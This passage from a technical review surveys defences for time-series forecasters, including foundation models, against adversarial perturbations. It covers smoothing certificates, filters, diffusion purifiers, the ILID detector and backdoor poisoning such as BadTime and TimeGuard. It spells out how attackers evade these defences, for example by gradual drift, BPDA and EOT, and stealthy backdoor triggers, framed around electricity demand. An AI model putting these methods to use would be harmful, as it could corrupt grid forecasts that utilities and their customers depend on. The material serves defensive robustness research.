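DeepAR already draws sample paths, so using 100 noisy copies of the input window adds fairly little work. TimesFM returns its quantiles in a single run, so 100 noisy copies require 100 runs.

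A certificate needs many more than that, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 90% of the noisy forecasts in the sample stay below the line's capacity, the defender must use a value of p below 90% to be 99.9% confident that the guarantee holds, and this weakens the guarantee. The table shows the effect for a perturbation of length σ. The times assume the first TimesFM with a 512-step window, running on one TPU core at the speed reached in its pretraining.

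| Noisy copies | Value of p the defender can rely on | Guaranteed probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.015 s |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.15 s |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 1.5 s |

A utility that forecasts 1,000 series every hour could certify them all, using 10,000 copies of each, in about 25 minutes on one core. For a million meters, it would need about 400 cores running continuously. That is about 400 core-days of computation every day, whereas ten-step adversarial pretraining of the same model takes 240 to 350 core-days and is done only once.

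### Tighter certificates for continuous outputs

The Gaussian bound uses only one fact about the noisy forecasts, the share that satisfies an event. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that the limit for long inputs applies to every smoothing method that uses only this probability, and suggests collecting more information about the model. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, do this for models that return a number. Their simplest certificate uses the variance C of the noisy outputs. The average output moves by less than a tolerance t as long as the perturbation is shorter than

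R = σ · √( ln(1 + t²/C) )

If the tolerance equals the standard deviation of the noisy outputs, R is 0.83σ. A stronger version also estimates the steepness of the smoothed model, written G, the length of its gradient. The largest possible shift for a perturbation of length R is then

√(C − σ²G²) · √( exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² ) + R·G

For a linear model, C equals σ²G², so the first term vanishes and the bound is exactly R·G. The first term therefore comes from the part of the model's behaviour that a linear function doesn't explain. A forecaster that is close to linear would get a nearly exact certificate, which makes the method promising for forecasting.

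Zhang and Frank tested it on a network that estimated the rotation of images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Adding the gradient raised the average certified length from 0.090 to 0.210. They also used PGD to search for the shortest perturbation that pushed the estimate outside the tolerance. On average, the perturbation it found was 3.4 times as long as the certified length. The true limit lies between the two, so a model may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

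This average excludes 18 of the 100 images because the search reached its maximum length on them. The certificates for two other images were wrong, since PGD found a harmful perturbation inside the certified length, in one case at 0.39 of that length. All the certificates rest on estimates from random samples, with a 95% confidence level and a large-sample approximation. An operator who makes thousands of forecasts a day should require much higher confidence, which takes more samples or gives a weaker bound. Each future step also needs its own certificate, although all can use the same noisy runs.

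### A certificate for changes in timing

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues certify robustness to a different kind of change, measured by dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW stretches or compresses two series in time to match them as well as possible, then measures the distance between them. If the same evening peak occurs at 6 p.m. in one series and 7 p.m. in another, their DTW distance is small even though their point-by-point distance is large.

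The certificate is for anomaly detectors, which give each window a score and raise an alarm above a threshold. It starts with percentile smoothing, which proves that the decision stays the same for every perturbation shorter than some length r. It then converts r into a DTW distance. For each time step, the method takes the highest and lowest readings within a few steps on either side. The gap between the current reading and the further of these two is its slack, roughly how much warping alone can change it. Let R be the square root of the sum of the squared slacks, and M the largest slack. If r is no larger than R, warping alone might carry the window outside the certified region and there is no guarantee. Otherwise the paper gives the certified DTW distance as

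√(M² + r² − R²) − M

This formula seems to overstate the guaranteed distance. The proof assumes that an attacker puts all the change beyond the slack into a single reading, but an attacker who spreads it over all the readings can leave the region that smoothing covers with a smaller DTW distance. The argument supports a guarantee of only r − R. For example, if 50 readings alternate between 0 and 0.1 and r = 1, every slack is 0.1, R is 0.71, and the published formula gives a guaranteed DTW distance of 0.61. If an attacker reports 0.15 for every 0 and −0.05 for every 0.1, the altered window has a DTW distance of at most 0.41 from the original, but its point-by-point distance is 1.06, which is outside the region that smoothing covers. The safe DTW distance here is 0.29. This correction reduces the published distances but not the share of windows with some guarantee, because both formulas require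 r to exceed R.

With 1,000 noisy copies of 50-step windows, that share ranged from 11% to almost 100% across eight datasets and three detectors. It also fell as windows grew longer. On data from computer servers, one detector had a guarantee for 93% of 10-step windows, 78% of 50-step windows and 41% of 200-step windows. R adds up slack from every reading, so it grows with the window, while r does not.

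Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also attacked one of the detectors with warping perturbations. On telemetry from a Mars rover, its F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.896 to 0.694. Under the same attack, a smoothed detector with an ordinary certificate scored 0.672, slightly worse than no defence, and their own version scored 0.784. The certificate does not explain this measured improvement, because the attack budget was a dynamic time warping distance of 1, while the average certified distance for this detector and dataset was only 0.057.

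The method does not yet extend to forecasting. Its designers name classification as a next step and do not mention forecasts. The conversion from length to DTW distance would work for any smoothed output with proven bounds, including the median of a forecast. But foundation models often use windows of 512 readings or more, and few windows that long would be likely to get a guarantee.

A more basic difficulty is that a forecast should change when the timing of its input changes. If the evening peak really has moved an hour later, a good forecast moves tomorrow's peak too. A certificate that requires every future value to stay nearly fixed would favour models that miss the change. Yoon and colleagues' general definition of robustness allows for this, because it compares the new forecast with a suitably transformed version of the old one. Nobody appears to have combined that definition with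 a warping certificate.

### A limit on every defence

If a forecaster subtracts each window's mean and adds it back to the forecast, raising every reading by ε raises the forecast by exactly ε, whatever the model's weights. Smoothing does not change this, because the forecast from every noisy copy of the window also rises by ε. So when each reading can change by up to ε, no correct certificate for this model can bound the change in the forecast below ε.

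Removing the normalisation would not help. Suppose a window shows steady demand of 100 MW and the attacker can shift it by 5 MW. The real demand may be 95 MW, raised by 5, or 105 MW, lowered by 5. The window is identical, so any model must give the same forecast in both cases. If demand stays at its real level, a forecast of 100 MW is wrong by 5 MW either way, and any other forecast is worse in one of the two cases.

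*Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) proves a general form of this argument. Even if the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is known, the worst-case error is at least half the range of outcomes that fit the altered input. In the example the range is 10 MW, so even the best possible prediction, the midpoint, can be off by 5 MW.

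The size of this unavoidable error depends on the series. If demand continued the slope of its last hour for ten hours, the outcomes consistent with a given observed window would span 42ε, and no defence could guarantee an error below 21ε. This is also the most an attacker can shift the forecast of the linear rule that extends the last-hour slope. For such a series, the rule's sensitivity comes from the series itself rather than from a flaw in the model.

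Peng and Yang also show that when a model has to learn the relationship from data, its best achievable worst-case error is the ordinary estimation error plus the unavoidable part, up to constant factors. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) extends this result to average measures of error and shows that the ordinary error dominates when attacks are small. Both works treat general regression, not time series specifically, but the conclusion is plausible for forecasting. For example, the average error of Anand and Pappas's electricity forecaster is 6.5% without any attack, and a uniform shift of 1% would add about one percentage point at most.

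Likewise, if the normalisation also uses the window's standard deviation, raising every reading by 5% raises the forecast by 5%. Anand and Pappas's scaling attack relies on the similar assumption that the forecast grows in proportion to the input, so the attacker can work out how far to scale the window without access to the model.

This limit also applies to filters, purifiers and detectors whose only input is the window. A detector that flags the false 100 MW window must also flag the same window when demand really is 100 MW. In a live system the operator might notice when the false shift begins, but a new factory or a cold spell can cause a similar step, and an attacker can introduce the shift gradually. With hourly data and a 512-step window, the start of the attack drops out of the model's input after about three weeks.

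A forecaster needs information from outside the input window to tell a false change of level from a real one. A utility could compare its customers' meter readings with the total measured at the substation, which an attacker who controls only some of the customers' meters cannot alter. It could also check temperature records to see whether a cold spell explains a rise in the readings.

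## How filters, purifiers and detectors work

Filters, purifiers and detectors all process the input window before the forecaster uses it. Of the three, researchers have tested only detectors in any detail on foundation forecasters.

### Moving averages

The simplest filter replaces each reading with the mean of the last m readings:

(x_t + x_{t−1} + … + x_{t−m+1}) / m

Suppose demand is steady at 100 MW, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 2 MW. A moving average over m = 4 readings always covers two of 102 MW and two of 98 MW, so the filter returns exactly 100 MW. Any even width cancels this pattern. An odd width leaves 1/m of the perturbation, which is 0.4 MW for m = 5.

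Averaging m readings divides the standard deviation of independent random errors by √m, so averaging four readings halves it. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant shift, so if the attacker adds 2 MW to every reading, the average also rises by 2 MW. No defence can remove this shift using the window alone.

How much a moving average helps therefore depends on the shape of the attack, which depends on the model. A forecaster that relies on differences between neighbouring readings is vulnerable to an alternating attack, while one that relies on their average level is vulnerable to a constant shift. The rule that extends the last hour's slope ten hours ahead relies on differences. The table shows the effect of averaging four readings before applying this rule, when demand is rising by 1 MW per hour and the attacker can change each reading by 1 MW.

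| Effect on the ten-hour forecast, in MW | No filter | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift an attacker can cause | 21 | 6 |
| Clean error, steady rise | 0 | 1.5 |
| Clean error, rise began in the last hour | 0 | 8.25 |

The filter and the rule together form another linear forecaster, with weights of 2.75 on the last reading, 0.25 on each of the three before it and −2.5 on the fifth most recent. The absolute weights sum to 6. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter and repeats the old attack moves the forecast by only 2.5 MW, so testing the filter with that attack would make it look more than twice as good as it is.

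Averaging the input adds very little computation to a forecast. For a window of 512 readings, it takes about a thousand additions and subtractions, while one run of the first TimesFM on the same window takes about 6.4 billion operations.

### Delay and the end of the window

The drawback of a moving average is its slower response to real changes. On a steady rise, the average lags by (m − 1)/2 steps, or an hour and a half for four hourly readings. After a sudden jump, it needs m readings to reach the new level.

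Averaging also flattens daily cycles. If demand follows a smooth 24-hour wave, averaging four hourly readings keeps 96% of the swing between day and night. Averaging 16 readings cuts random errors to a quarter but keeps only 41% of the swing, and averaging 24 removes the cycle completely. Most electricity forecasts depend on that cycle, so the filter has to average only a few readings at a time.

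A centred average uses equal numbers of earlier and later readings, which avoids the delay, but the newest reading has no later neighbours. The operator can narrow the average towards the end of the window, but then the last reading reaches the model unfiltered. Repeating the last reading to fill the gap is not much better. With a width of five, the last reading and its two copies are three of the five values averaged, so 60% of a false change to that reading gets through.

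A filter's weakness here is a problem because, in Zhang and colleagues' study of foundation models, the most sensitive readings clustered just before the forecast.

### Medians and rounding

A median filter replaces each reading with the median of that reading and its neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on an image recognition contest, describes it as robust to isolated large errors and good at preserving edges. If five hourly readings are 100, 101, 180, 102 and 103 MW, a median filter over all five replaces the 180 with 102, while averaging them would give 117.2. The filter removes the one-hour spike whether it is false or real.

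A median over five readings can withstand two false ones, but an attacker who controls three can choose the result. It can also fail against the alternating attack that a moving average cancels. On a flat series, that attack shifts three of any five neighbouring readings in one direction and two in the other, so the median equals the majority value and the perturbation passes through at full size. On images, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that an attacker who knew about median filtering did not need to make larger changes.

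Coarse rounding removes a small change unless the change carries the reading across a rounding boundary. With rounding to the nearest 10 MW, a reading of 103 MW becomes 100 MW whether or not an attacker adds 1 MW. But if the attacker adds 1 MW to a reading of 104.5 MW, the rounded value rises from 100 MW to 110 MW, so rounding turns a 1 MW change into a 10 MW one.

If readings are rounded to the nearest 10 MW and spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, adding 1 MW to all of them moves one rounded reading in ten by 10 MW, so the average still rises by 1 MW. With a linear forecaster, an attacker who knows about the rounding can shift the forecast as far, on average, as without it. Rounding also adds a typical error of 2.9 MW to clean readings. With a deep model, it may mainly block the gradient, which stops PGD but not query-based attacks. The first Chronos models already round their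 inputs, yet SimBA, a query-based attack, more than doubled their error on one dataset.

### A filter in front of a forecaster

The closest test of smoothing on real forecasters involves models that self-driving cars use to predict where nearby vehicles will go from their last few positions. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked three of these models by altering a vehicle's path by at most one metre, which raised the average prediction error by about 150%. The altered paths changed acceleration unusually often, so smoothing was a natural defence.

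Linear smoothing has been tried in two ways. The first smooths both the training data and the live data, which means retraining the model. The second keeps the existing model and smooths a path only if a detector flags it. The detector is either a classifier trained on accelerations or a simple limit on how much acceleration may vary. The second method doesn't blur ordinary inputs, but it gives smoothed paths to a model trained on raw ones.

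Smoothing and random perturbations in the training data together cut the error under attack by 28%, so the result doesn't isolate the filter's contribution. If that reduction applies to the average attack, the error would still be about 1.8 times its clean level. The models use only 4 to 15 past positions, which leaves the filter little to average. A forecaster with hundreds of hourly readings might benefit more. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that these defences are less effective when the attacker adapts to them.

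### Purification with a diffusion model

A moving average treats every fast change as noise. A purifier instead learns from clean data which changes are normal. Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise. The developer adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to clean windows and trains the network to estimate it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) turned this into a defence for image classifiers. For a time series, the steps are:

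1. Shrink the received window slightly and add noise: x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount.
2. Estimate the noise in x′ with the network and remove part of it.
3. Repeat step 2 with less noise each time, then pass the result to the main model.

The added noise partly masks the perturbation, and the network removes both as it moves the window towards patterns it learned from clean data. Too little noise leaves the attack in place. Too much hides real detail, which the network must then generate itself, and *NADD* (2026) describes how a purified image can end up in the wrong class as a result. A purifier for demand data could similarly make an unusual public holiday look like an ordinary weekday.

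Each step requires another run of the network, so computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes. Purifiers for live data therefore use very few steps.

### Purifiers on sensor data

No published study appears to have tested a generative purifier in front of a forecaster. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers of sensor readings. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) used data from 41 grid sensors in the western United States that record power, voltage and frequency 30 times a second. A neural network classified each 12-second window of readings as normal operation or one of three kinds of disturbance. The study had 2,468 labelled windows and kept a fifth for testing.

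The table gives the classifier's F1 score as a percentage. C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The last column gives the processing time per measurement with 160 sensors.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 8.5 | none |
| Rounding and smoothing | 95.1 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 86.8 | 41.7 | 4 ms |
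| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 42.4 | 3 ms |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 80.1 | 76 ms |
| Diffusion purifier | 96.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 91.4 | 34 ms |

The purifier was the best of these defences under every attack in the table and reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. Cheng and colleagues needed only three denoising steps. Their settings imply added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, not much more than the attack limit of 0.05. They prove that adding the noise brings the attacked window closer to the clean one, but with these settings the distance shrinks by only about 0.3%. Nearly all the protection comes from the denoising, and the proof for that stage assumes that the network responds smoothly to small changes.

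The comparison is a little unfair to filters because the low-pass filter smoothed quite gently. Readings taken 30 times a second can contain frequencies up to 15 hertz, and the filter kept everything below about 10. The difference between the filter's results under BIM and PGD is also odd. It restored the score to 92.7 under one attack and only 60.4 under the other, although in these tests the attacks differ only in PGD's random start, and the paper doesn't explain why.

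Singular value decomposition keeps only the strongest patterns that the sensors share. It did far better than the filters against the hardest attacks, which suggests that much of the benefit of purification here comes from comparing sensors. That comparison isn't possible for a forecaster that uses only one meter's history.

All the attacks targeted the classifier alone. A stronger attacker would aim at the purifier and classifier together.

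The purifier could be too slow for these sensors, since it takes 34 milliseconds with 160 sensors and a new measurement arrives every 33 milliseconds. An hourly demand forecast leaves plenty of time to run it.

### A purifier that uses physics

*A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tested purification at a factory that heats and shapes steel bars. A network uses six seconds of readings from nine signals to decide whether each bar is defective. The data cover more than 40,000 bars, and the attacks change each reading by up to 1 to 3% of the signal's physical range.

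One version of the purifier also uses a simple simulation of the production line. After each denoising step, it adjusts the window to reduce violations of physical limits, such as a temperature that changes too fast or an energy total that doesn't match the simulation. The latency column gives the time within which the system processed 95% of the bars.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Latency |
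|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 61.0% | 32 ms |
| Low-pass filter and clipping | 92.9% | 68.4% | 36 ms |
| Diffusion purifier | 92.1% | 73.2% | 148 ms |
| Diffusion purifier with physics | 92.8% | 81.5% | 193 ms |

Physical limits raised accuracy under attack by more than eight percentage points. An electricity purifier could use similar limits, such as the fastest rate at which a building's load can change. In a small test where the attacker took the purifier into account, accuracy fell by about another 4.5% at the largest attack budget.

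The absolute figures are less impressive. About 91% of the bars are sound, so a rule that passed every bar would be right 91% of the time under any attack, although it would miss every defect.

The system uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the window before purification and expands it afterwards. On clean data without purification, the autoencoder's typical error was 2.3% of the signal range, about as large as the attacks it was meant to help remove. A classifier can tolerate this error because most bars stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. A forecaster would pass some of it on to every forecast, though random errors do less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

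Both of these purifiers were trained on data from the same system they later protected, but a purifier for a foundation model such as TimesFM would have to recognise normal behaviour in retail sales, river levels and electricity demand alike. That would require its own large pretraining run. A utility that forecasts only its own load could train a much smaller purifier.

The factory's purifier processed about six windows per second on one desktop graphics card. At that rate, purifying one window from each of a million meters every hour would take about 46 cards, although processing windows in batches should reduce the number.

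### Detecting attacks by splitting the window

Ma and colleagues designed their detector, ILID, for foundation forecasters. It needs no access to the model's parameters and no examples of attacks. It relies on the fact that these models accept windows of different lengths:

1. Split the window into interleaved parts. A window of 480 hourly readings gives one part with the odd-numbered readings and another with the even-numbered ones.
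2. Make a separate forecast from each part.
3. Measure how similar the forecasts are, normally by their Pearson correlation, and average the results if there are more than two parts.
4. Raise an alarm if the similarity is below a threshold.

On clean data, both parts of the window show the same trend and cycles, so their forecasts should roughly agree. An attacker tunes the perturbation to the full window, and each part contains only a fraction of that perturbation, in a different arrangement, so the forecasts tend to disagree. A real one-hour spike also appears in only one part, so it could trigger a false alarm.

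If the window passes, the operator uses the ordinary forecast from all 480 readings. The parts together are as long as the original window, so ILID roughly doubles the computation for a model like TimesFM. With TimeGPT, the number of calls matters more. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 calls, or about one cent each. A forecast with two to four parts would need three to five calls, including the one for the full window, and would cost about three to five cents.

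Ma and colleagues set the threshold using only clean windows. In their main tests, they scored a set of these windows and used the second-lowest score as the threshold. For TimeGPT on ETTh2, the transformer data, the threshold was a correlation of 0.915. One of the 66 clean windows scored below it, so they expected a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

This expectation is too low. If new clean windows resemble the old ones, the chance that one falls below the second lowest of 66 scores is 2 in 67, or 3%. Seasonal changes could raise that chance further, because the threshold came from the first half of each dataset and the test data came from the rest.

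### How often ILID is wrong

Ma and colleagues tested ILID on TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM, which adapts an ordinary language model to forecasting. They attacked the models with DGA, the query-based method of Liu and colleagues, using ETTh2 and electricity consumption data from Northern Illinois and Romania. For TimeGPT, the table gives the range across three part lengths.

| Model | Dataset | Clean test windows | Missed attacks | False alarms |
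|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 66 | 0–3.0% | 0–4.5% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 82 | 3.7–7.3% | 0% |
| TimeGPT | Northern Illinois | 134 | 0.7–4.5% | 0.7–5.2% |
| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 69 | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| TimeLLM | Romania | 99 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| TimeLLM | Northern Illinois | 113 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| TimesFM | ETTh2 | about 103 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| TimesFM | Romania | about 103 | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM | Northern Illinois | about 103 | 1.0% | 3.9% |

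ILID also worked on data outside the energy sector. When TimeLLM forecast exchange rates between the US and Australian dollars, ILID missed 2.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean windows.

Ma and colleagues then ran white-box attacks on TimesFM with the Northern Illinois data. ILID detected every FGSM and BIM attack and missed 1% of the PGD attacks, with false alarms on 3.9% of clean windows. This is a strong result against serious attacks, since the PGD attacks had more than doubled the forecast error. But the test used only about 103 windows, so the 1% is a single missed window. The true miss rate could easily be as high as 5%, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10%.

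Of the 21 missed attacks that Ma and colleagues list, seven did not increase the average absolute error. Another raised it from 0.406 to 1.245, about three times its clean value.

### Tuning the detector

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. With TimesFM on ETTh2 and segments of 128 readings, a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on the data used to set it missed 8.7% of attacks and gave 1.9% false alarms. A threshold that allowed 3% missed 2.9% of attacks and gave 5.8% false alarms.

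ILID may be more sensitive to the choice of similarity measure than Ma and colleagues conclude. Pearson correlation ignores differences in level and scale, so two forecasts can correlate perfectly even if one is always 50 MW higher. Replacing it with a measure based on ordinary distance cut the missed attacks on Northern Illinois from 6.8% to 1.0%, with no false alarms.

If the model subtracts the window's mean and later adds it back, a constant shift moves the forecasts from both parts by the same amount, so neither measure would detect it. Scaling the whole window up slightly would also leave the forecasts in close agreement.

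Comparing more pairs of forecasts did not help either. Four parts give six possible pairs. On the Romanian data, TimeGPT's detector missed one of 82 attacks when it compared a single pair and five when it compared all six. Using a single pair also requires only two extra calls.

Ma and colleagues also tried updating the threshold as new data arrived. Each window that passes adds its score to the list, and the oldest score drops out. This reduced missed attacks on all three datasets they tried. On Northern Illinois, missed attacks fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, but false alarms rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. False alarms could keep rising over a longer period, because only scores above the threshold can join the list. If the threshold is always the second-lowest score, it can never fall. An operator could avoid this by also adding the scores of flagged windows that turn out to be clean.

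### Attackers who know about ILID

These attacks targeted the full-window forecast, and the detector looked for the disagreement they caused among forecasts from parts of the window. None of the attacks tried to prevent that disagreement. Ma and colleagues argue that randomness makes the detector hard to attack directly, because the defender can choose the length of the parts, how to sample them and which pairs of forecasts to compare. With six pairs, there are already 63 possible selections.

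They tested four lengths with TimesFM on Northern Illinois. Missed attacks ranged from 1.0 to 6.8% and false alarms from 1.0 to 5.8%, so the defender can vary the length and still have a working detector. But the defender chooses the length at random only once and then keeps it fixed, like a password, because each setting needs its own threshold. The tests show that ILID works at several settings, but not whether one perturbation could evade it at all of them.

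The test that Ma and colleagues call adaptive uses a sparse attack, which changes only 40% of the readings. It raised TimesFM's mean absolute error to 0.403, nearly as high as the 0.425 under the ordinary attack. With parts of 64 readings, ILID missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the ordinary ones, a difference of about one window. Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks are easier to detect because each altered reading has to change more. That is plausible, but the sparse attack is also not designed to evade the detector, so the test only shows whether ILID can detect a perturbation that doesn't cover the whole window.

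A different detector did much worse against selective attacks. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how closely other examples surround an input in the model's internal representation. On household power data, its F1 score was between 0.27 and 0.60 against attacks that did not target particular time steps. When the attacker picked steps by the width of the prediction interval, the score fell to between 0.02 and 0.25. If a tenth of the windows are under attack, flagging every window scores 0.18, so the detector often did little better than flagging everything. The forecaster was a small convolutional model, and nobody seems to have compared the two detectors on the same model and attacks.

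### After the alarm

A false-alarm rate of 3.9% means almost one false alarm a day for each series forecast hourly, or more than 900 a day for a utility with 1,000 series. If one window in 1,000 is under attack and ILID catches 99% of attacked windows, only about one alarm in 40 is genuine. Staff could not investigate every alarm, so the response would have to be largely automatic.

The operator still needs a forecast after a window is flagged. ILID doesn't repair the window or indicate which readings are false, and the forecasts from its parts may also be wrong. The operator could repeat demand from the same hours a week earlier, taken from trusted records, or smooth the flagged window, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did with vehicle paths. It could also use a simpler model based on weather and the calendar, which doesn't need the suspect meter.

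Each of these substitutes will usually be less accurate than the main model on clean data. If the substitute has twice the error and the false-alarm rate is 3.9%, the average clean error rises by about 3.9%. During an attack, the system's accuracy depends on the substitute, but Ma and colleagues do not test one.

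## What input-level defences leave uncovered

Filters, purifiers and detectors leave four main gaps. An attacker can design a perturbation to evade the defence, make changes that look like ordinary data, or poison the training data. Faults can also alter a series far more than any perturbation budget allows. Adversarial training helps against perturbations designed to evade a defence and against some changes that look ordinary, but it does little about poisoned training data or such faults.

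### Attacks designed around the defence

An attacker who knows about a filter can treat the filter and the forecaster as one model and run PGD on the combination. A moving average is a weighted sum, so gradients pass through it. In the earlier ten-hour example, an attacker who accounted for the filter could move the forecast more than twice as far as one who ignored it.

Rounding is harder to attack because it leaves no usable gradient. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the defence were a smooth function. For rounding, the attacker can assume that the output equals the input, which is nearly true. The same assumption often works for a purifier because it returns roughly the window it received.

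A random defence gives a different gradient on every run. An attacker can run it several times and follow the average gradient, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This requires knowing the distribution the defence draws from, but not predicting individual draws. Averaging eight runs reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

These methods discredited many preprocessing defences in image recognition. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients hard to use, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The defeated defences included input transformations and a purifier, but adversarial training with PGD withstood the attacks.

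*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives a recent example of such a test. The attack combined BPDA and EOT, with 20 PGD rounds and eight runs of the defence in each, or 160 runs per audio clip. This took so much computation that the test covered only 240 clips and left out one purifier that needs three diffusion passes. On one of the two deepfake detectors, the new purifier scored 14.2% on the study's overall error measure. A standard diffusion purifier scored 18.3%, which was worse than the 15.8% for the best simple audio transformation.

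This computing time would not protect an hourly forecast. The factory purifier described earlier processes about six windows per second, so 160 runs would take less than half a minute.

Few researchers have tested forecasters with attacks optimised against their defences. Yoon and colleagues attacked their smoothed forecaster directly, but Ma and colleagues did not optimise their sparse attack to evade ILID. No one appears to have published an attack optimised against a filter, purifier or detector in front of a foundation forecaster.

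Against ILID, such an attack would have to move the full-window forecast while keeping the forecasts from the parts in agreement. Ma and colleagues rely on randomness to prevent this, and suggest building each part from a random selection of readings, for example 60% of them. But an attacker could use EOT to average over many possible splits. It is unknown whether one perturbation could work on enough of them at once.

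Adversarial training largely avoids this problem. The defence is in the model's weights, so an attacker who runs PGD on the trained model is attacking the defence too. The remaining danger is that a weak search during training can miss perturbations as harmful as Anand and Pappas's scaling attack. A developer who also wants a filter can keep it in place during adversarial training, so that the model learns to resist the perturbations that get through.

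### Changes that look normal

Suppose demand is steady at 100 MW and an attacker adds 0.01 MW in the first hour, 0.02 MW in the second and so on. After 500 hours, the latest reading is 5 MW too high. A four-hour moving average lags by an hour and a half, so it removes only 0.015 MW of the error. ILID's odd-numbered and even-numbered readings both contain the same gradual rise, so their forecasts should agree. A purifier trained on real demand will probably not remove the rise, because its training data includes similar growth.

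Adversarial training with a budget of 5 MW covers this drift, because the budget allows any pattern of changes up to that size. But the model can only learn to rely less on all slow trends, including real ones. With a budget of 1 MW, training covers only the first 100 hours of the drift.

An attacker can also change only a few readings and choose when to do so. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues studied this with an attacker who has the model's parameters but sees only a rolling window of recent data, and must decide whether to attack as each reading arrives. They used the household power data and minute-by-minute records from 25 homes in Austin, Texas, with about 500,000 readings per home.

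On the Austin data, the selective attack, which targets only chosen time steps, produced errors on those steps up to 2.42 times as large as the non-selective attack of Krishan and colleagues. The published results do not give the error on the chosen steps without an attack. With FGSM, tripling the attack size from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error under the selective attack only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error under the other attack rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to an attack size of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07. Most of the difference probably arises because the chosen steps were hard to forecast even without an attack.

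The detection results are more worrying. On the Austin data, the detector's F1 score was 0.20 to 0.27 against the selective attacks and 0.24 to 0.42 against the others. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to false alarms on clean readings and say the detector still catches most attacks. This can't explain the lowest score on the household data, 0.018. If a tenth of the steps were under attack, the detector would have caught at most about 9% of the attacks, however many false alarms it raised.

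Their forecaster predicts only a single step ahead, and they did not test slow drifts.

Adversarial training can also leave a model open to well-timed attacks, because it minimises the average error under attack. The model can do well overall and still be vulnerable in a small share of windows, such as those just before the evening peak, which an attacker can then target. The developer could give those windows extra weight in training, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

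### Tampering with the training data

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns during training. The attacker inserts a short pattern, called the trigger, into the training data and follows it each time with a false future, such as a surge in demand. The model learns to forecast that false future whenever the trigger appears in its input. It forecasts normally on other inputs, so ordinary validation doesn't reveal the backdoor.

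*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a victim who pays an outside company to train a forecaster. The attacker controls the training but cannot change the model's architecture. Earlier backdoors worked on forecasts of at most 12 steps, and BadTime extended this to 720. In 720-step forecasts on the ETTh1 electricity-transformer data, the triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's chosen outcome by an average of 0.505. The same model's ordinary forecasts differed from the actual values by 0.508, so it produced the attacker's chosen outcome about as accurately as it forecast normally.

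Across seven datasets and six models, the backdoor raised the average error on clean data by only 0.7%. The trigger changed 14 readings in each of two series. Xiang and colleagues kept its values within the historical range and penalised sudden jumps. Two anomaly detectors averaged scores between 0.44 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a crude shift of three standard deviations in place of the trigger, the same detectors scored between 0.63 and 1.00.

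*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 backdoor defences from classification to forecasting. Three of them inspect inputs while the model is in use. The best averaged a detection score of 0.55, barely above chance. One reason is that an attacker usually poisons only some of the series, so the clean series mask the signal when a detector judges the whole window. The three defences also took between 4 and more than 100 times as long as an ordinary forecast.

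Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, TimeGuard, works during training and judges each series separately. It has two stages:

1. Build a small pool of trusted windows for each series. A window enters the pool only if a second model can reconstruct its past from its future, and if it does not closely resemble many other windows. Poisoned windows tend to fail because the false link runs only from past to future, and because they are unusually alike.
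2. Train on this pool, then gradually enlarge it to half of the windows, preferring those that the model fits well and that still look distinctive.

The table shows the results against BackTime, an earlier attack that learns its triggers. The second column gives the mean absolute error on clean data. The third gives the average distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's target, so higher is better for the defender.

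| Dataset | Clean error: undefended → TimeGuard | Distance from the attacker's target |
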